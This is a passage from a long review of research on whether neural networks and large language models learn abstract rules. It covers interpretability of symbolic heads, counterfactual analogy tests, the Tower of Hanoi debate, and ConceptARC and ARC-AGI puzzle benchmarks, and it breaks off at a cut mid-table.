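Dimitriadis and Samothrakis then built two networks whose last layer fills each pixel of the output by copying a pixel from the input. One network can copy each pixel from a different place, independently of the others, and it got roughly 80% of the pictures right. The other can only move whole rows and whole columns, which suits a task about sliding things, and it got every picture right in both tests.

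The copying layer let the researchers check how the networks moved the shape. A network that finds the shape and moves it should shift the shape's pixels by six places and leave the background alone. The researchers measured how far each pixel's shift was from this ideal, as a fraction of the error that random shuffling would produce. A hand-written program that finds the shape scored 0 for both shape and background. The networks moved the shape's pixels correctly, but their error on the background was typically about half that of random shuffling. The network with the perfect score rearranged rows and columns without treating the shape separately. On a second task, which required rotating a shape by 90 or 180 degrees, none of the networks generalised usefully.

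The result clearly shows that a designer's choice can produce a perfect out-of-distribution score, but it is less informative about what networks learn. The network with the perfect score could not have moved a shape without moving the rest of its rows or columns, so some of what the check found was already built into its design. The other network could have left the background alone but didn't. Because all black pixels look the same, copying the wrong one never caused an error in training. A patterned background would probably have exposed the problem without any inspection of the network.

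### The geometry of unseen rules

Most hidden layers are much harder to interpret than that copying layer because they are long lists of numbers. But each list can be treated as the coordinates of a point, so researchers can see which inputs end up close together. *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning*, by Jiaqi Shang, Gabriel Kreiman and Haim Sompolinsky, does this with a matrix puzzle called SimplifiedRPM. The solver sees a row of three pictures that follows a rule, such as "all the shapes are the same", and must decide which of two other rows follows it too.

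Each of the 40 rules applies a relation to an attribute. The networks started from random weights, learned to name 35 of the rules from rows that followed them, and were tested on the other five. They had no names for these five, so the researchers treated the row that produced activity closer to the sample row's as the network's choice. The withheld rules could still have familiar parts. A network tested on "constant shape" might have trained on "constant number" and on another relation between shapes.

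All four architectures scored above the 50% expected from guessing. They were the ResNet-50 and vision transformer from the same-or-different experiments, the Wild Relation Network, and the Scattering Compositional Learner. The last, which applies one shared module to different attributes, made the fewest errors.

Shang and colleagues also gave puzzles to 25 people recruited online, using 13 pairs of rules. People got 27.0% wrong. The Scattering Compositional Learner got 26.8% of the same puzzles wrong after training that left out the relevant rules. The pairs that were harder for the network also tended to be harder for people (a rank correlation of 0.62), and people took longer over them (0.90). Thirteen pairs is a small sample for these comparisons. The network had also trained on an enormous number of examples of the other rules, while the people had no training on the puzzles but had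 a lifetime of experience with shapes and numbers. The similar error rates show that a network can reach human accuracy on these puzzles, but they don't show that it learns the rules as people do.

To explain the errors, the researchers treated all the rows that follow one rule as a cloud of points. The network makes a mistake when the sample row's point is closer to a point in the wrong cloud than to another point in its own. How often this happens depends mainly on:

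- the gap between the centres of the clouds, compared with the width of the right cloud;
- their relative sizes, since points in a very spread-out cloud are far from one another;
- the number of directions in which the right cloud spreads, because random differences in many directions tend to average out;
- whether the clouds stretch towards each other, which makes them harder to separate.

A formula combines these into a signal-to-noise ratio. The predicted error rate is 50% at a ratio of 0, about 16% at 1 and about 2% at 2. The predictions were close to the measured errors for all four architectures. The gap between the centres mattered most.

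All four networks had classified new examples of trained arithmetic rules more accurately than logical ones, but three of them had particular trouble with withheld arithmetic rules. A network could therefore do well on a relation in training and still struggle to apply it to a new attribute. As training widened the gaps, it also squeezed all the clouds, including those of the withheld rules, towards the few directions that separated the 35 trained rules. This suggests that training may make a network worse at recognizing a new rule that depends on some other distinction.

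The accurate predictions are less impressive than they sound, because the researchers calculated the ratio from rows that follow the withheld rules, and the same distances between points decide the network's answers. The formula explains errors in terms of a few properties, but it can't forecast from the training data alone how a network will do on an untested rule. When Shang and colleagues trained the best architecture to increase the ratio directly, its error on withheld rules was 16.2%, not significantly different from the error after ordinary training.

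### Variables inside language models

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for a mechanism and then altered it. Each prompt contained two complete examples of the ABA or ABB pattern from the infant study and an unfinished third, all made of randomly chosen tokens (words or pieces of words). Meta's openly available Llama-3.1 70B completed 95% of the prompts correctly.

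A transformer's attention layers contain many *attention heads*, each of which makes its own comparisons between items. The researchers proposed that three groups of heads do the work. Take the prompt "cup dog cup, sun map sun, hat pen", which should continue with "hat":

1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the last item of each complete example with the items before it. "Cup" matches the first item, so they mark it as an A. "Sun" gets the same mark.
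2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* continue the pattern of marks. Both complete examples ended in A, so the next item should be an A.
3. In later layers, *retrieval heads* find the token that fills the role of A in the unfinished example, which is "hat".

If this is right, the model is binding variables, since it works out that it needs A before it retrieves the value, "hat".

The main causal test used pairs of prompts. For example, the prompt above can be paired with "dog cup cup, map sun sun, pen hat", which follows ABB. The complete examples still end in "cup" and "sun", and the right answer is still "hat", but the roles differ. The test copies the symbol abstraction heads' output at those final tokens from the second prompt into the first. Nothing should change if the heads carry only the tokens. If they carry the roles, the model should treat the first prompt as ABB and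 move towards "pen", which is the answer to neither prompt. Yang and colleagues found shifts of this kind for the symbol abstraction heads and, at the end of the prompt, for the symbolic induction heads. To find the retrieval heads, they kept the rule the same and swapped the last two tokens, so that copying the output of a head that carries the answer would move the model towards the other token.

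Other evidence also supported the proposal. The heads drew on the positions it predicts. As the researchers switched off the highest-scoring heads of each type, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Switching off low-scoring heads in the same layers had a comparable effect only when almost all the heads were off. The middle group also differed from ordinary induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. That method doesn't work when every example has new tokens, and heads' scores on the two measures were only weakly correlated (0.13).

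The study covered 13 models from four families. It found the mechanism in Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1, but the evidence was unclear in the older GPT-2 models, which did poorly on the task and rarely had symbol abstraction heads. It also found similar stages in two other tasks, letter-string analogies and word analogies, though possibly in different heads.

These variables differ somewhat from those in a computer program, because the output of the first two groups of heads still contained some information about the particular tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain why a language model's reasoning, like a person's, can depend on what a problem is about. In the first version of the study, the patching tests used only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly, so they don't show why the model fails.

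The finding poses a problem for both sides of the dispute with Marcus. Nobody gave these models a component for variables like the one Webb and colleagues built into their binding network, yet they learned something that does a similar job. But what they learned looks like symbol processing, which Marcus had always said was necessary. Attention also has some relevant structure built in, since it compares items and keeps the comparison separate from the content it retrieves. Studying finished models can't show how much that structure contributed.

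### One skull, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a more pessimistic view. It examines networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors saw 15 pictures, each generated by a network, and picked the parents of the next 15. An evolutionary algorithm then varied the weights and wiring of the parent networks to produce the new pictures. There was no fixed goal, so someone whose egg began to look like a teapot could start breeding teapots instead.

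Each network receives the coordinates of a point and outputs that point's colour, so running it on every point produces a picture. Each hidden unit's activity across all the points also forms a picture, which makes these networks unusually easy to inspect. The researchers took a network that draws a skull and converted it into ordinary layers without changing its calculations. They then trained a second network with the same architecture to draw the same skull, using gradient descent from random weights.

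The two networks produce pictures that look identical, but their hidden units differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the units form a disorderly patchwork, and the left and right halves match only in the final output.

The researchers also altered one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight controlled the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight only distorted the picture. They call the trained network's organisation *fractured*, because it represents one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and *entangled*, because things that should vary separately affect one another. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), a theoretical paper, describes the general possibility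 that two internal representations match on every observation but behave differently under intervention.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues found the same contrast for two other pictures and with a more standard type of unit. They chose which weight changes to illustrate so that both networks appeared at their best, and they published all the others. So the contrast is probably real for these networks. They also conjecture that large models are fractured in the same way, and that this harms generalisation, creativity and later learning, but the skull pictures are only weak evidence for that.

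One reason is that every point of the skull was a training example, so the experiment could not test generalisation to new cases, and the trained network did not need to use the symmetry. Another is that the two networks differed in more than gradient descent. The evolved one grew from simpler networks, and people had chosen its ancestors, presumably in part because they looked orderly. The researchers suspect that the problem is the pursuit of a single fixed target rather than gradient descent itself, and they present the small networks only as an analogy for large ones.

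Their first example from a large language model is an old one, from GPT-3. The model correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but answered ten every time when the items were three chickens, two ducks and four geese. Such errors may disappear as models improve, and the researchers argue that the underlying fracture could remain even then. That is possible, but it means that good behaviour can never count against the conjecture, and researchers can test it only by inspecting the network. The evidence from inspection is mixed so far. The heads that Yang and colleagues found work for arbitrary tokens, which is the opposite of fracture, but if each kind of analogy has its own heads, the model has learned similar mechanisms several times.

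### When inspection and behaviour disagree

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) followed up the language-model study by training small networks from scratch, which let them control the data. The networks saw one ABA or ABB example and had to complete a second. Symbol abstraction heads appeared again, in the first layer, but the other two groups of heads did not. Instead, the network kept the two candidate tokens in separate parts of its activity and, depending on the rule, rotated the right one into the part that determines the output. Networks can therefore apply a rule over variables in more than one way, even in a task this simple.

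To find out when a network used such a mechanism, they calculated its average activity for the role of A and for the role of B, then subtracted one and added the other while it processed an example. The *flip rate* is the share of prompts on which the network switched to the answer for the opposite rule. It depended heavily on the variety of the training data:

| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
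| 200 different examples | Near 0% |
| 100,000 or more different examples | 100% |
| 50 tokens | 0% |
| 100 tokens, two rules | 5% |
| 100 tokens, ten rules | 95% |
| 500 or more tokens | Close to 100% |
| No token tied to one role | 98% |
| Every token tied to one role | Near 0% |

The networks trained on 200 examples also failed on new examples, which is consistent with what inspection found. In the last row, behaviour and inspection gave different results. Where each token always played the same role in training, the networks scored near the maximum on new examples from the training distribution, yet changing the role inside them had almost no effect. They could score well by learning which tokens tended to be As. When Li and Webb reversed the tokens' roles, networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed after such training, but those with larger vocabularies passed, so biased data made a shortcut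 available but didn't always lead to one. A low flip rate doesn't prove that a network uses a shortcut, since it might carry the rule in a form that this change doesn't affect.

The length of training also mattered. With 50 or 100 tokens, the networks showed hardly any sign of the mechanism when they first reached 95% accuracy. The flip rate rose sharply after much longer training, so high accuracy did not mean that learning had finished.

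The architecture made little difference. Transformers kept a flip rate of about 90% or more when the researchers removed features that seemed useful for handling variables, and even multilayer perceptrons developed the same signature. These results are consistent with the symmetry proof, which concerns symbols that never occurred in training. The reversed test put familiar tokens in new roles, which is the kind of generalisation that Elman had defended. The results do count against the idea that a network needs special built-in parts before back-propagation can find a rule over variables. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that even a two-layer model learned abstract templates and could complete them.

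A model can also score poorly even though it contains a working mechanism. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel traced the three stages in three families of language model while varying the number of examples in the prompt. The mechanism was already detectable and functional when accuracy was low, and individual heads contributed up to eight times as much with ten examples as with one. Patching in activity from prompts with a different number of examples raised accuracy with a single example from 17% to 88%. Some of that gain must come from the patch itself, which can bring in information about the rule. But the rest of the model could use that information without any change to its weights, so its low score with one example did not mean it lacked the machinery to apply the rule.

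## Controlled tests of large language models

The researchers who traced rules through language models used openly available ones. Outsiders can't examine most commercial models this way, so the evidence about them comes mainly from their answers. Pre-training makes those answers harder to interpret, because nobody outside the company that built a model knows exactly what text it trained on. A right answer may come from a rule or from a similar puzzle on some web page. By contrast, Weyde and Kopparti knew that the letters in their test were new to their small network because they had written its whole training set.

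Pre-training also changes a model's starting weights, so the symmetry proof no longer applies. Tests of a pre-trained model can show how much the structure it gained in pre-training helps with a new task, but not whether back-propagation would find the same rule from random weights.

Researchers change a familiar task so that memory won't help, but in a way that shouldn't matter to a solver who knows the rule. They call the result a *counterfactual task*. If a model's accuracy falls, the model may have relied on resemblance to its training data, or the change may have made the task harder for an unrelated reason. Most disputes about these tests are over which of the two happened.

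### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

In 1985, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed studying analogy with short strings of letters. The solver sees one string change into another and has to change a third string in the same way. The shuffled problems below use a made-up order of all 26 letters, which the tester writes out in the question. This order includes the sequences k w b f z t and q a h v g m.

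| Alphabet | Example | Problem | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | a b c d → a b c e | i j k l → ? | i j k m |
| Shuffled | q a h v → q a h g | k w b f → ? | k w b z |
| Shuffled, skipping a letter | q a h v → q a h m | k w b f → ? | k w b t |

In the second row, the last letter moves one place, from *v* to *g*, so *f* has to become *z*. In the third row, it moves two places.

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave problems using the normal alphabet to OpenAI's GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of problem without having been trained for the task. Webb, Holyoak and Lu concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged from its general training. In *Response* (2023), Hodel and West tried a shuffled alphabet and larger steps between letters. GPT-3 did poorly on both, while people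 still did well.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, made the changes more gradual. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with arbitrary symbols. Across all the alphabets, people got 75.3% right, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-3.5 35.0% and GPT-4 45.2%. People did about equally well with every alphabet. The models did worse with reordered letters than with the normal alphabet, and much worse still with symbols. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) reports that the models in Lewis and Mitchell's study got about 60% right with the normal alphabet.

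People were less robust when the problems became harder. In a longer study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell added problems in which the third string also differed from the first in kind. If a b c d becomes a b c e, for example, then i i j j k k l l should become i i j j k k m m. The table gives accuracy by the number of such differences:

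| Solver | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-3 | 48.8% | 33.3% | 19.4% | 16.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0% | 17.5% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4 | 45.2% | 27.1% | 21.9% | 19.5% |

People's advantage over the models was greatest on the simplest problems. Both people and models did badly on the hardest ones, whatever the alphabet. The columns aren't quite comparable, because the problems with two or three differences didn't use symbol alphabets, and GPT-3's problems with one difference didn't either.

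A "wrong" answer can still follow a rule. After seeing a b c d become a b c e, a solver might answer i j k e, following the rule that the last letter always becomes *e*. In Lewis and Mitchell's sample, about 39% of people's errors followed an alternative rule of this sort, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's.

### Was it only the counting?

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. To move two places along an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to work out where a letter stands in a list. When GPT-4 was asked for the interval between two letters at most two places apart, it was right only 10.8% of the time.

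They therefore tried a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. They didn't tell it to use this ability or hint that positions mattered. On the skipping problem in the table above, it wrote code to look up each letter's position, counting from 0. The letters q a h v were at positions 12, 13, 14 and 15, and q a h m were at 12, 13, 14 and 17. The model inferred that the last letter moves two places and ran more code to turn k w b f into k w b t.

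GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the problems without running code. When it could run code, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of 196 people. The accuracy of the code-running version fell to 22.5% when the researchers told it not to run any, so the improvement came from running code. Letting GPT-4 write out its reasoning without code helped much less. In an earlier version of the reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) list 50 mistakes by the code-running version in 120 problems, so it got about 58% right. Nine of those mistakes were on the ten problems that extended a sequence by skipping a letter, where it had not used code to measure the interval.

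GPT-4 probably did not succeed by remembering the problems. Its training data ran to December 2023, after Hodel and West had published their problems, but the model did almost as well on a second shuffled alphabet that the researchers made up to test for this.

The dispute is partly about whether the tests should assess a model alone or together with the software around it. This software, or *harness*, controls what the model sees, what it remembers and which tools it has. GPT-4 failed in one harness and matched people in another with a similar prompt. It wrote a program to find the second letter after *f*, which people don't need to do, so its solution wasn't humanlike in that respect. But it did work out that the problem depended on the letters' positions, and it translated an unfamiliar alphabet into familiar numbers. Webb and colleagues point out that people also solve new problems by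 restating them in familiar terms.

Difficulty with counting doesn't explain all of Lewis and Mitchell's results. Many of their letter problems needed only the next letter or the one before. When they asked GPT-4 directly for the next letter in an altered alphabet, it was right at least 99% of the time, but it often failed when it also had to work out that the problem required finding that letter.

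Lewis and Mitchell's results on *digit matrices* are even harder to explain by problems with counting. In these puzzles, which Webb, Holyoak and Lu invented for their first study, the solver fills the blank in a 3-by-3 grid of digits. If the rows are 2 2 2, 5 5 5 and 6 6 blank, the answer is 6. The blank was always in the bottom right corner in the original puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell placed it at random in one test and replaced the digits with symbols in another.

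| Solver | Original puzzles | Blank in a random place | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

New symbols made almost no difference to the models' accuracy, although they had caused small networks with one-hot codes to fail. Moving the blank cut the models' accuracy by about 33 points. GPT-4 could locate the blank, giving the right position in all nine cases when asked. Accuracy may have dropped because a blank in the last place lets a language model continue a text, as it was trained to do, while a blank in the middle requires it to use the same rule differently.

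These scores all come from models of 2022 to 2024, and the weakness in counting has shrunk since then. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six recent models on counting letters, among them Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Claude models. With reasoning switched off, the models got 80.3% of 3,000 answers right, and with high reasoning they got 99.3% right. Both Claude models were right every time in both settings. The test used only five different questions, each asked many times, and counting letters is a different task from finding places in a shuffled alphabet. Even so, we can't infer from GPT-4's 21.7% how models of 2026 would score on the shuffled problems.

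### Larger puzzles

Small networks often fail when a problem grows, and Marcus has pointed to the same failure in language models. He relies on tests of *reasoning models*, which are language models trained to write out long intermediate steps before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) gave such models four kinds of puzzle in increasing sizes. Accuracy collapsed beyond a certain size rather than declining gradually.

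Their best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom, stands on one of three pegs. The solver must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move *n* discs, first move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, then move the largest disc, then move the other *n* − 1 back on top of it. If T(n) is the number of moves, this gives

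T(n) = 2·T(n − 1) + 1,

and since one disc takes one move, T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. The same short rule covers every size, but the number of moves roughly doubles with each disc. Eight discs need 255 moves and 15 discs need 32,767.

Critics replied that this measures endurance more than reasoning. A solver that knows the rule perfectly but makes a mistake on one move in 10,000 would complete an eight-disc puzzle about 97% of the time and a 15-disc puzzle less than 4% of the time. Models can also write only a limited amount in one answer, and at five tokens a move, the 15-disc solution would take more than 160,000 tokens.

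*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a way around both problems. In its test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 had to write a short program that would print the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 discs. They did so with very high accuracy, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. The comment describes this test as preliminary and concludes from it that the models' reasoning was intact.

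That conclusion is too strong, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model could write the program from memory. GPT-4's code for the shuffled alphabet was better evidence of generalisation because the alphabet was new. The Hanoi programs do show that a model can produce the general rule as code and still fail to carry it out over a long list of moves.

Shojaee and colleagues answered a related objection, that sampling caused the collapse. A language model normally picks each token at random, weighted by probability, so a long answer gives it many chances to pick a bad one. The researchers made DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, always choose the most probable token, and it still collapsed at eight discs. With sampling it did slightly better, solving 18.2% of eight-disc puzzles and collapsing at nine. This rules out random choice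 as the main cause, but errors could still have accumulated because the most probable token can also be wrong.

Their stronger evidence comes from shorter puzzles. Performance collapsed at 24 moves in Checker Jumping, where the solver swaps two sets of counters by sliding and jumping them, and at only 11 moves in River Crossing, a puzzle about ferrying people who can't all be left together. An output limit can't explain failures on solutions this short. Critics also objected that some of the larger River Crossing puzzles had no solution. If so, the scores on those puzzles are meaningless, but the objection doesn't apply to a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

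The fourth puzzle, Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks, shows why the puzzle size at which a model collapses is hard to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at four blocks when it always chose the most probable token, but not until 30 when it sampled. The weights were the same in both cases, so four blocks can't be the limit of what the network had learned.

These models all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. The results show that they could have the right rule and still fail to carry it out over many steps, but do not establish a limit for 2026 models.

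### Written reasoning outside the training distribution

Reasoning models get much of their advantage from the steps they write. If those steps follow general rules, they should still work on problems unlike those in training. If they only imitate the look of earlier solutions, they should look plausible but be wrong on such problems. Nobody can test this cleanly on a commercial model without knowing its training data.

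In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch in an artificial environment called DataAlchemy. Because they controlled all the data, they could move a test away from the training distribution by changing only its task, length or format. Changing only the format is like asking a familiar question in unfamiliar wording. They found that the models' written reasoning was brittle under all three kinds of change, and they call it a "mirage" outside the training distribution.

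This is good evidence that writing out steps is not enough to make a network a general rule-follower. Lake and Baroni's meta-learning network had a similar limit with longer outputs.

Zhao and colleagues' results from small models are much weaker evidence about frontier models, only partly because frontier models are larger. The small models had narrow training, so it was easy to find a task outside it. Frontier models are trained on a huge variety of tasks, lengths and formats, so a change that takes a small model outside its training distribution may leave a large one well inside. In Li and Webb's small networks, more varied training examples also led the networks to solve a task using something like variables instead of shortcuts. Zhao and colleagues' explanation could be right for models of every size and still not predict where a particular large model will fail.

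### Right answers from unintended rules

To find out which rule a language model used, testers can ask it to state the rule. One research group did this with *ConceptARC*, a set of puzzles based on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), thought ARC might be too hard to be useful, so they made simpler puzzles around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". They made several puzzles for each concept so that one lucky answer would have little effect on the results.

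In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 was far behind people on abstract reasoning puzzles. GPT-4V, which received the puzzles as images, did substantially worse than GPT-4 did with text.

Two years later, on text, the gap had closed. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested three reasoning models of 2025 on 480 ConceptARC problems. In the text version, digits from 0 to 9 stand for the colours. The table gives the share of grids that were exactly right at the first attempt, with a medium amount of reasoning:

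| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | | | 73.0% | |

The researchers also had each model state its rule and sorted the rules by hand. Some rules captured the intended idea, some fitted all the examples but relied on something the designers hadn't intended, and the rest were wrong.

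In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and a person wrote roughly that. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number representing their colour, and remove the first two. This fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude answered correctly, but its rule was to look for the least frequent numbers and choose the second smallest.

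With Python available, about 27% of the right answers from o3 and from Gemini came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. About another 19% of people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify, so the true figure for people could be higher. People's rules also referred more often to objects and shapes, while the models' rules referred more often to cells, rows and values.

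With images, the models had the opposite problem. They stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid:

| Model, images with Python | Intended rule | Right grid |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 40.0% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.5% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.4% | 6.9% |

When the puzzles came as images, the models often misread the size of the grid, so they could understand the change and still draw the result wrongly. Accuracy therefore understated the models' ability to abstract from images, although it overstated that ability when the puzzles came as text.

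A model's stated rule doesn't prove how it reached its answer, though the grid matched the rule in more than 90% of the cases Beger and colleagues checked. When they ran 48 of the problems three times, a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. The share of rules in each category therefore describes a tendency and doesn't show that a model has one fixed way of solving a given puzzle.

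The unintended rules may have been reasonable. The models received grids of digits, in which 3 is smaller than 7, and nothing in the examples rules out a pattern based on that order. People saw colours, which have no such order. Nobody has tested whether people given the digits would take the same shortcuts. Beger and colleagues accept this and don't call the unintended rules incorrect, but they point out that others had cited high scores on the same digits as evidence of humanlike abstraction. A rule based on the colours' numbers would also fail if someone renumbered the colours, a change that a person looking at the picture wouldn't notice.

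### New puzzles for models of 2026

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so later models may have trained on it. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles around the same 16 concepts, and used it to make 1,600, each with three examples and ten test grids. A solver who has found the rule should get all ten right, apart from slips.

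The tests covered only openly available models, which were not the strongest of 2026. The best of them, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.2%. Solving all ten is a strict standard, since a solver who knew every rule but slipped on 5% of grids would meet it only 60% of the time. But slips at that rate can't explain a score of 23%, so the model must often have used a rule that worked for only some grids, or applied the right one very unreliably.

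Flaws in the puzzles don't seem to explain the models' failures. The researchers checked every puzzle by hand, and in 68.9% of the puzzles at least one model solved each of the ten grids. But they didn't test people, so the results can't show how far the models are from human performance.

Relations between objects were again hard. Qwen3.5-27B got 83.3% on puzzles about finding the centre, but 40.3% on ordering objects, 36.3% on "same and different" and 33.3% on counting. The small image networks had also struggled with sameness, although the language models received text instead of images. The counting score may be low partly because the new puzzles show a count as coloured stripes laid over the grid.

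The language models averaged 54.4% on the original ConceptARC and 31.2% on the new puzzles. They may have scored lower on the new puzzles partly because they had already seen the original ones, and partly because the new ones are harder.

Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small transformer, with about 18 million weights, from a random start. With three examples of each puzzle, it got 17.6% of the test grids right. With 24 examples, it got 77.4% right, and all ten grids in 58.3% of the puzzles, which beat every language model in the study. The comparison is uneven, because the language models had only three examples and no training on the puzzles. Still, it gives a rough idea of how much more data a network needs when it starts without built-in structure. The small network could learn most of these rules, but it needed eight times as many examples, and its test grids came from the same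 programs as its training grids.

### Using one rule in five ways

A person who has grasped a rule can usually do more with it than produce the next answer. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested this with five models of 2026. Three came from companies in the United States (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two from companies in China (MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5). After seeing the examples for an ARC puzzle, a model had to do five things, each in a separate session:

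- write a program that carries out the rule;
- judge which of five new pairs of grids follow it;
- make up a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

On 400 public puzzles, which some of the models had probably trained on, the three commercial models from the United States produced the right grid in the ordinary test 84 to 89% of the time. Models passed all five new tests on far fewer puzzles, from 21% for MiniMax to 58% for Gemini. Some of this drop comes from requiring five passes, since a model that passed each test 80% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 33% of the time.

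The ranking also changed. Claude and Gemini were about equal in the ordinary test, but Gemini led by 20.6 points on all five. Kimi scored lowest in the ordinary test but matched Claude on all five.

The researchers then made 50 new puzzles that no model could have seen. No model passed all five tests on more than 8% of them. Models did worst at writing a correct program (6 to 25% success) and best at working backwards (29 to 71%).

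The study has no human comparison for these low figures. The designers kept a puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could produce the right grid, but they didn't have people attempt the five tests. They also generally ran the models at low reasoning effort to save money and time. The results show that a model can pass the ordinary test and still fail at other uses of the rule, but not that people would do much better on all five tests.

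Their evidence that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly is weaker than it looks. When a model's program was right but its answer in another test was wrong, the program agreed with that answer only 21.1% of the time on the public puzzles. But a correct program and a wrong answer will nearly always disagree, whatever the model understands. Each test also took place in a new session, so the model had to work out the rule again without its earlier program.

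GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 of the public puzzles in one run and on 188 in another, but it passed only 146 in both. It passed each of the other 81 in only one of the two runs, so it could find and apply the rules for those puzzles, but not reliably.

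## The ARC-AGI puzzles: people and machines on rules neither has seen

The ConceptARC puzzles take their format from Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. Chollet designed the corpus with the concern that a high score means little if nobody knows how much a system practised for the test.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that developers can make a system skilled at a task by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying practically unlimited training data. Skill gained in either way gives little evidence of how the system would cope with something its developers hadn't planned for. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using abilities that would also serve for other things. We can't infer the same about a program whose skill came from built-in knowledge or vast amounts of training data.

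Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His definition accounts for the range of tasks, how hard it is to generalise to them, what the system knew at the start and how much experience it needed. Suppose two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same strength at a new game, one after 50 matches and the other after five million. By this definition, the player who needed 50 matches is more intelligent.

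A test of intelligence in this sense needs rules that nobody could have practised, with only a few examples of each. It should also assume only knowledge that every solver has. ARC-AGI relies on what psychologists call *core knowledge*, such as simple counting and the idea that the world consists of objects, which children typically acquire before the age of four.

One objection is that the puzzles are all of one kind. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark built on this definition may measure aptitude at a class of abstraction puzzle rather than general intelligence. Every puzzle uses grids, so a solver can get used to the format even though each rule is new.

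### One puzzle, from examples to answer

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format of the puzzles. A puzzle has at least two example pairs, usually about three, and each pair has an input grid and an output grid. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours. The solver has two attempts to produce the output grid for a new input.

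Here is a small made-up puzzle in which 0 is black and 5 is grey:

| Example 1, input | Example 1, output | Example 2, input | Example 2, output | Test input | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 2 0 0 | 0 2 0 0 | 3 0 0 0 | 3 0 0 0 | 0 8 0 4 | 0 8 0 4 |
| 0 0 0 0 | 0 2 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 3 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 8 0 4 |
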